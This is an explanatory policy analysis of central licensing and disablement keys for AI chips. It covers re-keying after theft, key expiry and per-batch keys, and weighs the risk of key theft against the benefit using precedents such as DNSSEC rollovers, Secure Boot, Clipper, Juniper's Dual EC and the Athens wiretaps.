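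The change went better than planners had feared. Of 35,719 resolvers in the study, 970 (2.7%) began to reject valid signatures within the next 56 hours, and another 747 (2.1%) stopped checking signatures. Some of these may have had unrelated problems. Of the 359 that showed the clearest signs of trouble with the new key, 218 recovered within an hour, and only three still had problems when the measurements ended. In *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018), ICANN reported hearing of outages at only two internet providers.

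ICANN had struggled to tell in advance which machines would fail. In early 2018, the share of resolvers reporting only the old key rose, mainly because of one VPN provider's app. The reports did not show how many people relied on each resolver. A regulator would have better information if it kept a register of chips and required an attestation from each one.

Old keys can also return after a successful change. By the end of July 2019, almost 39% of reporting resolvers listed the old root key again. Müller and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise to software that still came with the old key, including a widely used version of Ubuntu Linux. An AI chip warehoused since before a theft could likewise still have the old key. The chipmaker should therefore re-key its unsold stock, and the regulator should refuse to license a chip until its attestation shows the new key.

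ICANN changed the root key again on 11 October 2026. It had said in July that more than 95% of reporting resolvers had already adopted the new key. On 15 October, it announced that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports of problems on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). It plans to revoke the previous key on 11 January 2027.

Resolvers had 21 months to obtain the new key before ICANN began using it. A regulator whose key had been stolen could not wait that long. But it could practise with planned rotations and find out before an emergency which chips had trouble. A presentation to DNS-OARC, an organisation for DNS operators, says the intention is to replace the root key every three years. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the creation of the next key for 30 April 2027.

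### Replacing Secure Boot certificates

Microsoft's 2026 replacement of its Secure Boot certificates is a closer parallel in one respect, because PCs store these certificates in their firmware. The original certificates date from 2011, and some expired on 24 and 27 June 2026, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates* (2026). The change affected virtually every Windows device, according to iTnews' *Windows Secure Boot certificates expire in June, Microsoft warns*.

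The manufacturer usually owns a PC's platform key, but Microsoft often has a second type of key on the same PC. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that anyone with such a key can update the lists of software that the PC accepts or blocks at start-up. Microsoft could therefore deliver the new 2023 certificates through Windows updates. It sent them in stages, and only to PCs that had shown they could install updates successfully.

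HP's April 2026 firmware updates stopped some business laptops and workstations from booting when they tried to apply the certificates, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026). Others kept asking for the recovery key to their encrypted disks. HP later released corrected firmware. No one seems to have published a failure rate for the whole change.

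Some older computers may not receive replacement Secure Boot certificates. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) warns that some need new firmware from their manufacturer, which may be available only while the manufacturer still supports them. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* says that PCs running unsupported operating systems, including Windows 10 without extended security updates, will not receive the certificates. A government that required licensing would need chipmakers to keep providing firmware for as long as people used the chips. It would also need a plan in case a chipmaker went out of business.

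A mixture of old and new keys can cause problems even when every update works. Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears* says that some new PCs may trust only the 2023 certificates and refuse to start from older network boot software. Microsoft also told organisations not to switch to network boot software signed with the new certificate until all the target PCs trusted that certificate. During a re-keying, a regulator would similarly need to know which key each chip trusted, or it might send a licence that the chip would reject.

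A PC that misses the deadline still starts and runs normally, but Microsoft says it cannot receive new Secure Boot protections, so it might not block newly discovered malicious boot software. Letting PCs keep running is sensible, because owners would be angry if their machines stopped working on a fixed date. But the expiry date alone does not make a PC reject software signed under an old certificate, so a thief could still use a licensing key that expired in this way.

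### Making old keys expire

If a chip stopped accepting a licensing key after a year and needed a new one to keep working, a smuggler could not keep the old key in use by refusing updates. The smuggler could install the latest firmware, but whoever stole the old private key would not have the new one and could not sign licences for the chip.

The chip would need a reliable way to detect when the year was over. A trusted clock, like the one flexHEG needs, would require a battery to keep time while the chip was off, and a smuggler might remove the battery. If the chip lost the time, it should therefore not run until it received a signed message with the correct date and a nonce the chip had just issued. The key that signed those messages would be another target, because a thief who had both keys could send the chip false dates to keep it from detecting the end of the year.

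Under the 2024 design, the chip could instead count licences, as with the numbered limits on issuing keys. If the firmware accepted only 47 licences of Petrie's example size under each public key, a chip running continuously would need a new key after about a year.

If keys expired yearly, every chip would need an update each year, even if nobody had stolen a key, and a faulty or late update could stop lawful owners' chips from working. Chips could accept the next key a few months early to give owners time to update. A thief might steal the next key too, but would have to steal a new one every year.

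Expiry is harder to add to the 2025 design, partly because its designers would have to build every future public key into the silicon before the first chip went on sale.

### Using a separate key for each batch

Giving each batch of chips its own licensing key would reduce the number of chips the regulator has to re-key after a theft. This works only if the regulator stores the keys separately. If all the private keys are in the same hardware security module (HSM), an intruder who can extract one can probably extract the rest.

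With the 2024 design, the chipmaker could release different firmware for each batch. This is harder with the 2025 design, because manufacturers print chips with templates called photomasks, and every chip from the same set has the same fixed key. Each batch would need at least one different mask. Alternatively, the chipmaker could put ten public keys in every chip and use fuses to select one, but that would bring back the risk of misconfiguration that Petrie wanted to avoid by fixing the key in silicon.

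### Re-keying a million chips

Suppose a million H100s use the 2024 design, in ten batches of 100,000. The regulator cannot reach 50,000 of them (5%) over a network. Of these, 40,000 belong to lawful owners who isolate their machines, and 10,000 are diverted. Both groups are spread evenly across the batches. A thief then steals one licensing key.

| | One key for all chips | One key per batch |
|---|---|---|
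| Chips that trust the stolen key | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Online chips to update | 950,000 | 95,000 |
| Lawful offline chips to update by hand | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Diverted chips that could run on forged licences | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The online chips would be the easiest to update, but the update would probably fail on some of them. If it failed on 2.7%, the same share as the resolvers that began to reject valid signatures in 2018, that would be about 25,700 chips if all chips shared a single key, or 2,600 if each batch had its own. AI chips might do better or worse than resolvers, but either way the regulator should try the update on a few thousand chips before sending it to the rest.

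The result for the lawful offline chips depends on how long their licences last. Suppose technicians can update 1,000 of these chips a day, renewals are evenly spread, and the regulator immediately stops signing licences with the old key.

With a single key and 7-day licences, the licences on about 5,700 lawful offline chips would expire each day. After a week, 33,000 chips would have stopped, and the last would not restart until day 40. If each chip costs $25,000 and lasts four years, the lost time would be worth about $11 million. With 90-day licences, only about 440 would expire each day, so technicians could update every chip before it stopped.

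With batch keys, the regulator could keep the shorter licences. Only 4,000 lawful offline chips would need the update, and the licences on about 570 of them would expire each day. The technicians could update them all in four days without any chip stopping.

The regulator could also prevent stoppages by continuing to sign licences with the old key for chips awaiting an update. It would still have its own copy of the key, and signing with it would not let the thief do anything new. But owners would have less reason to update quickly, and a dishonest owner could delay the update to keep using forged licences.

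Neither licence period would stop a diverted chip with a supply of forged licences. But if each batch of chips had its own key, only 1,000 of the 10,000 diverted chips would accept licences forged with the stolen key. Those 1,000 would take more than nine months to pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations, compared with about a month for all 10,000 under a single key. Batch keys would not slow a smuggler whose chips all came from one batch.

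Combining batch keys with yearly expiry would do more. If the 1,000 chips' expiry dates were spread evenly over the year after the theft, the chips would have about six months left on average. Together they could perform roughly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations before they stopped, which is below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

If the thief had stolen a disablement key instead, updating the online chips would protect 950,000 of the million. Most of the others would already be hard to attack, because they have no network connection through which a forged stop command could reach them.

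## Do central keys create a target that outweighs their safety value?

A central key is worth having if the protection it gives outweighs the expected harm from its theft. A licensing key can be worth having even when theft is fairly likely, because a thief mostly undoes protection that licensing added. A disablement key has to be much more secure, because a thief could use it to stop chips that would have kept running if the key had never been created.

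Neither scheme is in use on AI chips, so the closest evidence comes from telephones and computer networks, where engineers built in special access and outsiders sometimes took it over.

### The case against central control

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025, is the best-known version of the argument. It calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and says they would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia argues that good security uses several layers so that no single failure can shut a system down. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It does not object to features like "find my phone", because the user chooses and controls them.

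Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. It earns money from every chip it sells, including those that buyers later divert, and a licensing regulator could turn its customers away. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes the White House adviser David Sacks saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. Nvidia also does not apply its principle to its own firmware-signing key, which already gives Nvidia great power over its customers' chips. But security experts who don't sell chips have made similar arguments for decades.

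Many of them began with the Clipper chip, which Nvidia cites as a warning. The US government announced Clipper in 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while still letting police listen with legal authority. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how it worked:

1. Two phones agreed on a session key, a secret number for that call.
2. Each chip encrypted the session key with its own permanent secret, called the unit key. It added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors.
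3. The chip encrypted this package with a key that all Clipper chips shared, and sent it along with the call.
4. Police who intercepted the call could open the package and read the serial number, which they gave to two escrow agencies.
5. Each agency returned its share of the unit key. The police combined the shares, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

The police needed both shares, so this was a 2-of-2 threshold scheme. In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a weakness elsewhere in the system. The receiving chip could validate a package only by its checksum, so a user could try random packages until the chip accepted one, which took about 65,536 attempts. The call would be encrypted as usual, but the package would be useless to the police.

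Blaze's trick let users evade the system but did not let anyone steal an escrowed key. NIST (1994) replied that Clipper still met its basic design objective and that its use was voluntary. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. Its growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target, and it required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it, a telephone device that cost more than $1,000.

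Clipper is therefore good evidence that a government can design a mechanism that is easy to evade and that few people want to buy. The scheme fell out of use before its database grew large, so it is weak evidence about how often thieves obtain central keys.

The argument returned when American and British officials asked for access to encrypted data in the 2010s. Neumann (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, written with 14 other experts including Blaze, raises three general problems:

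- **It reverses good practice.** Many systems delete encryption keys straight after use, so that a later theft exposes no earlier messages. Guaranteed access would require somebody to keep a way in.
- **It adds complexity.** Each new feature can interact with others and create flaws. Police would use the access secretly, which makes it harder to test.
- **It concentrates the target.** A thief with the authorities' keys could read whatever the authorities could. Police also want access quickly, which makes it impractical to keep the keys offline or split them among several holders.

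The experts suggest that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle, because every government would want the same access and someone would have to decide which ones deserved it. They also ask anyone proposing such a rule to publish concrete technical requirements first, so that outsiders can look for weaknesses. Petrie's chip designs partly meet this request, but they do not specify who would hold the keys.

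### How outsiders took over built-in access

#### Juniper's random-number generator

Juniper Networks sold devices that encrypted companies' remote connections. In 2008 it began using Dual EC, a random-number generator designed by the NSA. Dual EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the number from the result.

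The generator has a secret state, *s*. Each time it runs, it takes its output from *s* × *Q* and its next state from *s* × *P*. Suppose somebody knows the number *d* for which *P* = *d* × *Q*. They can then calculate:

*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

One output therefore reveals the next state and every later output. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues found in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that Juniper's devices revealed 30 of the 32 bytes an attacker needed, which left only 65,536 possibilities to try. The later outputs included the secret numbers that protected customers' connections, so *d* was in effect a master key.

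Nobody has shown that anyone knew *d* for Juniper's original *Q*. But in 2012 somebody got into the company's source code and replaced *Q* with another point, presumably one whose *d* they knew. Juniper distributed the altered software until December 2015. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack was practical by putting their own *Q* into a Juniper device and decrypting test connections.

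Juniper had tried to prevent this kind of attack by passing the output through a second generator. A programming error kept the second generator from ever running, and the laboratory that certified the product did not notice.

The Juniper intruders did not need to steal the original master key, so neither an HSM nor a threshold scheme would have stopped them. Somebody who could alter an AI chip's firmware before the chipmaker signed it could replace the regulator's public key in the same way. That swap would be easier to notice than Juniper's, because lawful owners' genuine licences would stop working. A careful intruder would avoid this by leaving the regulator's key in place and adding a second one.

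Under Petrie's 2025 design, the intruder would have to make the change before the factory produced the chips. Petrie recommends auditing the final chip design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips to check that they match it.

#### The Athens wiretaps

Ericsson built wiretapping functions into its telephone switches so operators could carry out court orders. In early 2003, an upgrade put this software on Vodafone's switches in Greece, even though Vodafone had not bought the separate program for managing wiretaps. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs what happened next.

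In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders altered 29 blocks of the switches' software so that they could start wiretaps themselves. The switches began sending copies of calls to the intruders' phones. The roughly 100 targets included the prime minister and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice.

The missing management program would have kept a list of authorised wiretaps, which an auditor could have compared with the active ones. The intruders also hid their activity from the switches' logs. Ericsson identified the rogue software only after about seven months, when the intruders' update stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone removed it at once, which probably warned the intruders before investigators could trace their phones. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not identify the intruders.

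The case is a warning about unused functions. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests that governments could require security features on AI chips but leave them unused until a threat appears. That would save honest owners trouble, but a powerful mechanism could go unmonitored. A chipmaker that installed a dormant off-switch would need to install a way to audit it at the same time.

#### Salt Typhoon

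American law requires telephone companies to help police set up legally authorized wiretaps, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025). Defense One (2025) reports that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, broke into the systems that several companies used for this. Those systems held the wiretap requests, so the hackers could have learned whom the authorities were watching. The group's wider campaign exploited some flaws that dated from 2018 and that many companies had never fixed, although fixes were available. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, says that Chinese state-sponsored hackers whose activity overlaps with Salt Typhoon's sought long-term access to networks in many countries.

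For AI chips, the closest equivalent would be theft of the regulator's records, which keeping the licensing key in a vault would not prevent.

These cases show that skilled attackers look for built-in access and can keep it for months or years. They cannot show how likely a takeover is, because people study the systems that failed and rarely count the ones that didn't. The attackers did not need to steal a private signing key in any of the three cases. A regulator that put most of its effort into guarding the key could still lose control through the software or records around it.

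### The case for central control

Supporters of on-chip controls first argue that the current rules are weak. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Under a working licensing scheme, the smuggler would have had to continue deceiving the regulator to keep the chips running.

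The CNAS report also argues that better controls could be narrower. Officials cannot currently tell who has a chip after export, so they restrict whole countries, blocking many harmless customers along with the dangerous ones. As AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips, the restrictions have to cover more hardware. If a regulator could withhold permission from a particular owner, it would have less need to block everyone else. Expiring licences could also force owners to install security fixes.

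Petrie's argument is more about emergencies. A leading laboratory might discover that a common way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Governments might then need to stop such work everywhere within days. Petrie notes that a regulator with a licensing scheme could delay licences broadly, including for chips whose location it did not know. Neither inspectors nor export controls on new sales could do that.

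CNAS says its proposals need no secret monitoring or back doors. It contrasts Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, a component that helps deter theft and ensure that an iPhone runs only legitimate software. The comparison shows that customers can accept hardware restrictions. But phone owners usually want the protection to work, whereas a smuggler has strong reasons to break a licensing lock and can take the chip to a laboratory to try.

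Intel On Demand is a closer parallel, because customers pay to unlock features of hardware they already have, and a dishonest customer could save money by defeating it. Ansari reports that RAND's researchers considered it similar to their own licensing proposal, in which an unlicensed chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel's product is evidence that hardware licences can work commercially, but it is weaker evidence that they would withstand attacks by foreign militaries, which are not among its customers.

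CNAS accepts that commercial mechanisms are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. It recommends public prizes for finding flaws and warns that rushed designs could force hard choices between security and usability.

### Which objections apply to licensing?

Clipper and the later police proposals were meant to allow access to private data. A licensing key or disablement key does not decrypt data, so a thief could not use either to read years of old messages. This removes much of the first objection in *Keys Under Doormats*. The paper's other objections still apply, but not equally to both kinds of key.

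| Objection | Licensing | Disablement |
|---|---|---|
| A thief could stop lawful chips | Only by exploiting a flaw in the licence rules | Yes |
| Losing the key would stop chips | Yes, as licences ran out | No |
| The key has to be ready at short notice | Yes in the 2025 design; much less so if licences last for months | Yes, if the aim is to respond to an emergency |
| The mechanism adds complexity and possible faults | Yes | Yes |
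| The lawful holder could abuse it | Yes, by refusing licences | Yes, by ordering chips to stop |
| Central records could help spies | Yes | Yes, if the holder keeps a list of chips and owners |

Nvidia's main security argument is strongest against disablement. A hacker who stole a licensing key could mostly just make chips run, which would help smugglers but would not directly shut down a hospital or an air-traffic system. Nvidia could fairly reply that destroying the licensing key would stop those chips too. Good backups reduce that risk, whereas extra copies of a disablement key only increase the risk of theft.

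The two also differ in how quickly the key must be used. A regulator could sign months of licences in advance with a key that it kept offline and split among several holders. This answers the third objection in *Keys Under Doormats* much better than the police proposals could. An emergency disablement key would be harder to protect this way, because its holders would have to agree and sign during the emergency. The 2025 licensing design has a similar weakness.

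Complexity counts against both, though on a different scale from the police proposals. Neumann and the other experts worried about hundreds of thousands of software developers each adding access to their own products. A few companies design most advanced AI chips, so reviewers would have far fewer designs to examine, but a flaw in one could affect a large share of the world's AI computing.

Nvidia's parking-brake comparison raises a different problem: the lawful holder might misuse the key. Licensing has this problem too, since Ansari's political objection to remote disablement covers chips that stop because someone withholds a licence as well as chips that are ordered to stop. Aarne and Petrie add that a country designing the licence mechanism for a rival's chips might deliberately leave a flaw that lets it restrict them in unexpected ways.

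Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries design the parts together and justify every choice to one another, perhaps building on open-source security chips. That would address Nvidia's complaint about secret back doors, but it would not satisfy people who think only the owner should control a chip, because licensing exists to override some owners' wishes.

### A break-even test

A simple model can show how safe a key has to be. Suppose that a scheme brings a benefit *B* if its key stays safe and a loss *L* if somebody steals it, compared with having no scheme. If the chance of theft is *p*, the scheme's expected value is:

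(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

This is above zero only if:

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI chips.

Suppose *L* is four times *B* for a disablement key. The limit is then 1/5, or 20%. If the key has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of theft over ten years is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. That is just under the limit, and the scheme's expected value is only about 8.5 points if *B* is 100. At 2.5% a year, the ten-year chance would be about 22%, and the scheme would do more harm than good.

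For a licensing key, suppose *L* is only a quarter of *B*, because theft mainly restores the situation that existed before licensing. The limit then rises to 80%, and the yearly chance of theft would have to reach about 15% for the scheme to fail the test over ten years. At 2% a year, the scheme's expected value is about 77 points.

The low loss assumes that governments' trust in the off-switch does not lead them to relax their export bans. If it did, and *L* rose to equal *B* as a result, the limit would fall to 50%. A flaw that let a thief stop lawful chips would lower it further.

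*B* and *L* are both averages over what might happen. Suppose stopping AI chips in an emergency would be worth 100 points, but the chance of such an emergency ever occurring is only 5%. The expected benefit of this use is then 5 points. If a hostile shutdown would do 20 points of harm, *L* is four times *B*, even though stopping the chips in an actual emergency would do five times as much good as the shutdown would do harm. People may therefore disagree about central keys because they disagree about how likely an emergency is, even if they agree about the danger of theft.

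*L* should also include only the harm that the new key adds. A thief who could already stop the same chips with the chipmaker's firmware-signing key would gain little from a disablement key. Limiting what the key can do would also reduce *L*. Ma and Forzani propose commands that can only slow chips down. If this restriction halved *L* to twice *B*, the limit for disablement would rise from 20% to 33%. But the restriction might also reduce *B*, since a slowed chip can still do dangerous work.

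The model leaves out the benefits gained in the years before a theft, which biases it against the scheme. Suppose instead that each safe year brings a benefit *b*, and that a theft causes a loss *L* and ends the benefit. The scheme is then worthwhile if the yearly chance of theft is below *b* / (*b* + *L*). With 10 points of benefit a year, the limit for disablement is 10/410, or 2.4% a year, close to the 2.2% in the simpler version. For licensing it is 10/35, or about 29%, almost double the earlier figure. But this version assumes that the loss is the same size whenever the theft happens, so these limits may be too high if governments come to depend on the scheme more each year.

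### Why a more valuable key is harder to keep

A bigger prize makes theft more likely because attackers work harder for it. Suppose a disablement scheme grows from one million chips to four million. The benefit and the possible loss both quadruple, so the break-even chance of theft over ten years stays at 20%. But if the larger prize doubles the yearly chance of theft to 4%, the ten-year chance rises to about 34%. The scheme's value would then fall from 8.5 points with one million chips to about minus 270 with four million.

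Four separate keys for a million chips each would still be worth about 34 points in total if each had only a 2% yearly chance of theft. The chance would probably be higher if the regulator kept them all in one building. *Keys Under Doormats* gives the example of the US Office of Personnel Management, whose poor security exposed the sensitive data of many federal agencies that relied on it.

Licensing would cope better with growth. At a 34% chance of theft, the four-million-chip licensing scheme would still be worth about 230 points, because 34% is far below the scheme's limit of 80%. But a very successful scheme could attract enough criminals and states to push the yearly risk well above 4%. Nobody knows how quickly the risk would grow with the value of the key.

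### Comparing four schemes

A scheme can pass the break-even test and still be a poor choice, because the test only compares it with doing nothing. The table therefore adds two alternatives. Split licensing requires several independent holders to approve licences, which is assumed to cut the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 0.5%. Location checks without enforcement show officials where chips are but cannot stop them, so they have a smaller benefit and a much smaller loss in the table. For these checks, "theft" means an attacker takes over the central system. All the figures are illustrative, and the table covers ten years.

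| Scheme | *B* | *L* | Chance of theft | Highest chance at which it pays | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disablement | 100 | 400 | 18% | 20% | 8.5 |
| Licensing | 100 | 25 | 18% | 80% | 77 |
| Split licensing | 100 | 25 | 4.9% | 80% | 94 |
| Location checks without enforcement | 30 | 3 | 18% | 91% | 24 |

With these numbers, disablement is better than nothing but worse than location checks. Licensing is better than location checks, and would remain so until *L* reached about three times *B*.

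Splitting the key adds only about 17 points to the value of licensing, while the same reduction in risk would add about 67 points to the value of disablement, raising it to about 76. A government that insisted on a disablement key would therefore gain the most from splitting it, but might also be the least willing to wait for several holders to sign.

The table probably overstates the benefit of disablement by giving it the same value as licensing, even though stop commands would rarely reach smuggled chips. They would mostly reach large, known data centres, which Petrie notes would be easier to govern through direct physical control. If the real benefit were 50 points instead of 100, the highest acceptable chance of theft would fall to 11%, and a key with a 2% yearly risk would not meet that limit.

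Companies could introduce location checks soon. Ansari rates software versions as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research, while hardware off-switches still need research and development. The Center for AI Safety argues that a check could use a software update and existing secure channels, and would confirm a chip's location only to within about 50 miles. It would not read the owner's data or affect the chip's work. The Center also says that the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches, but the relevant clause only avoids requiring them.

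Even a location check creates a target for theft, because a central list of where the world's AI chips are would interest smugglers, spies and saboteurs, as the wiretap requests would have interested Salt Typhoon's sponsors. The Center expects chip companies to hold this information and notify the government only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That limits official surveillance, but the companies would still have to protect their lists.

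The larger drawback of location checks is that they would do little to enforce a sudden worldwide pause, because a developer could break the pause without moving any chips. Location checks may be enough for governments that mainly want to reduce smuggling, but governments preparing for the kind of emergency Petrie describes would still have a reason to want licensing.

CNAS favours a gradual approach. Its December 2024 paper recommends starting with country-level location checks and funding research into stronger mechanisms. Its January report suggests that early licensing firmware could be an extra precaution on chips already approved for export to places with a high risk of diversion. If those chips would have been exported anyway, the main loss from a stolen key would be that extra precaution. A small scheme would also give attackers less to gain while researchers tested it for flaws.
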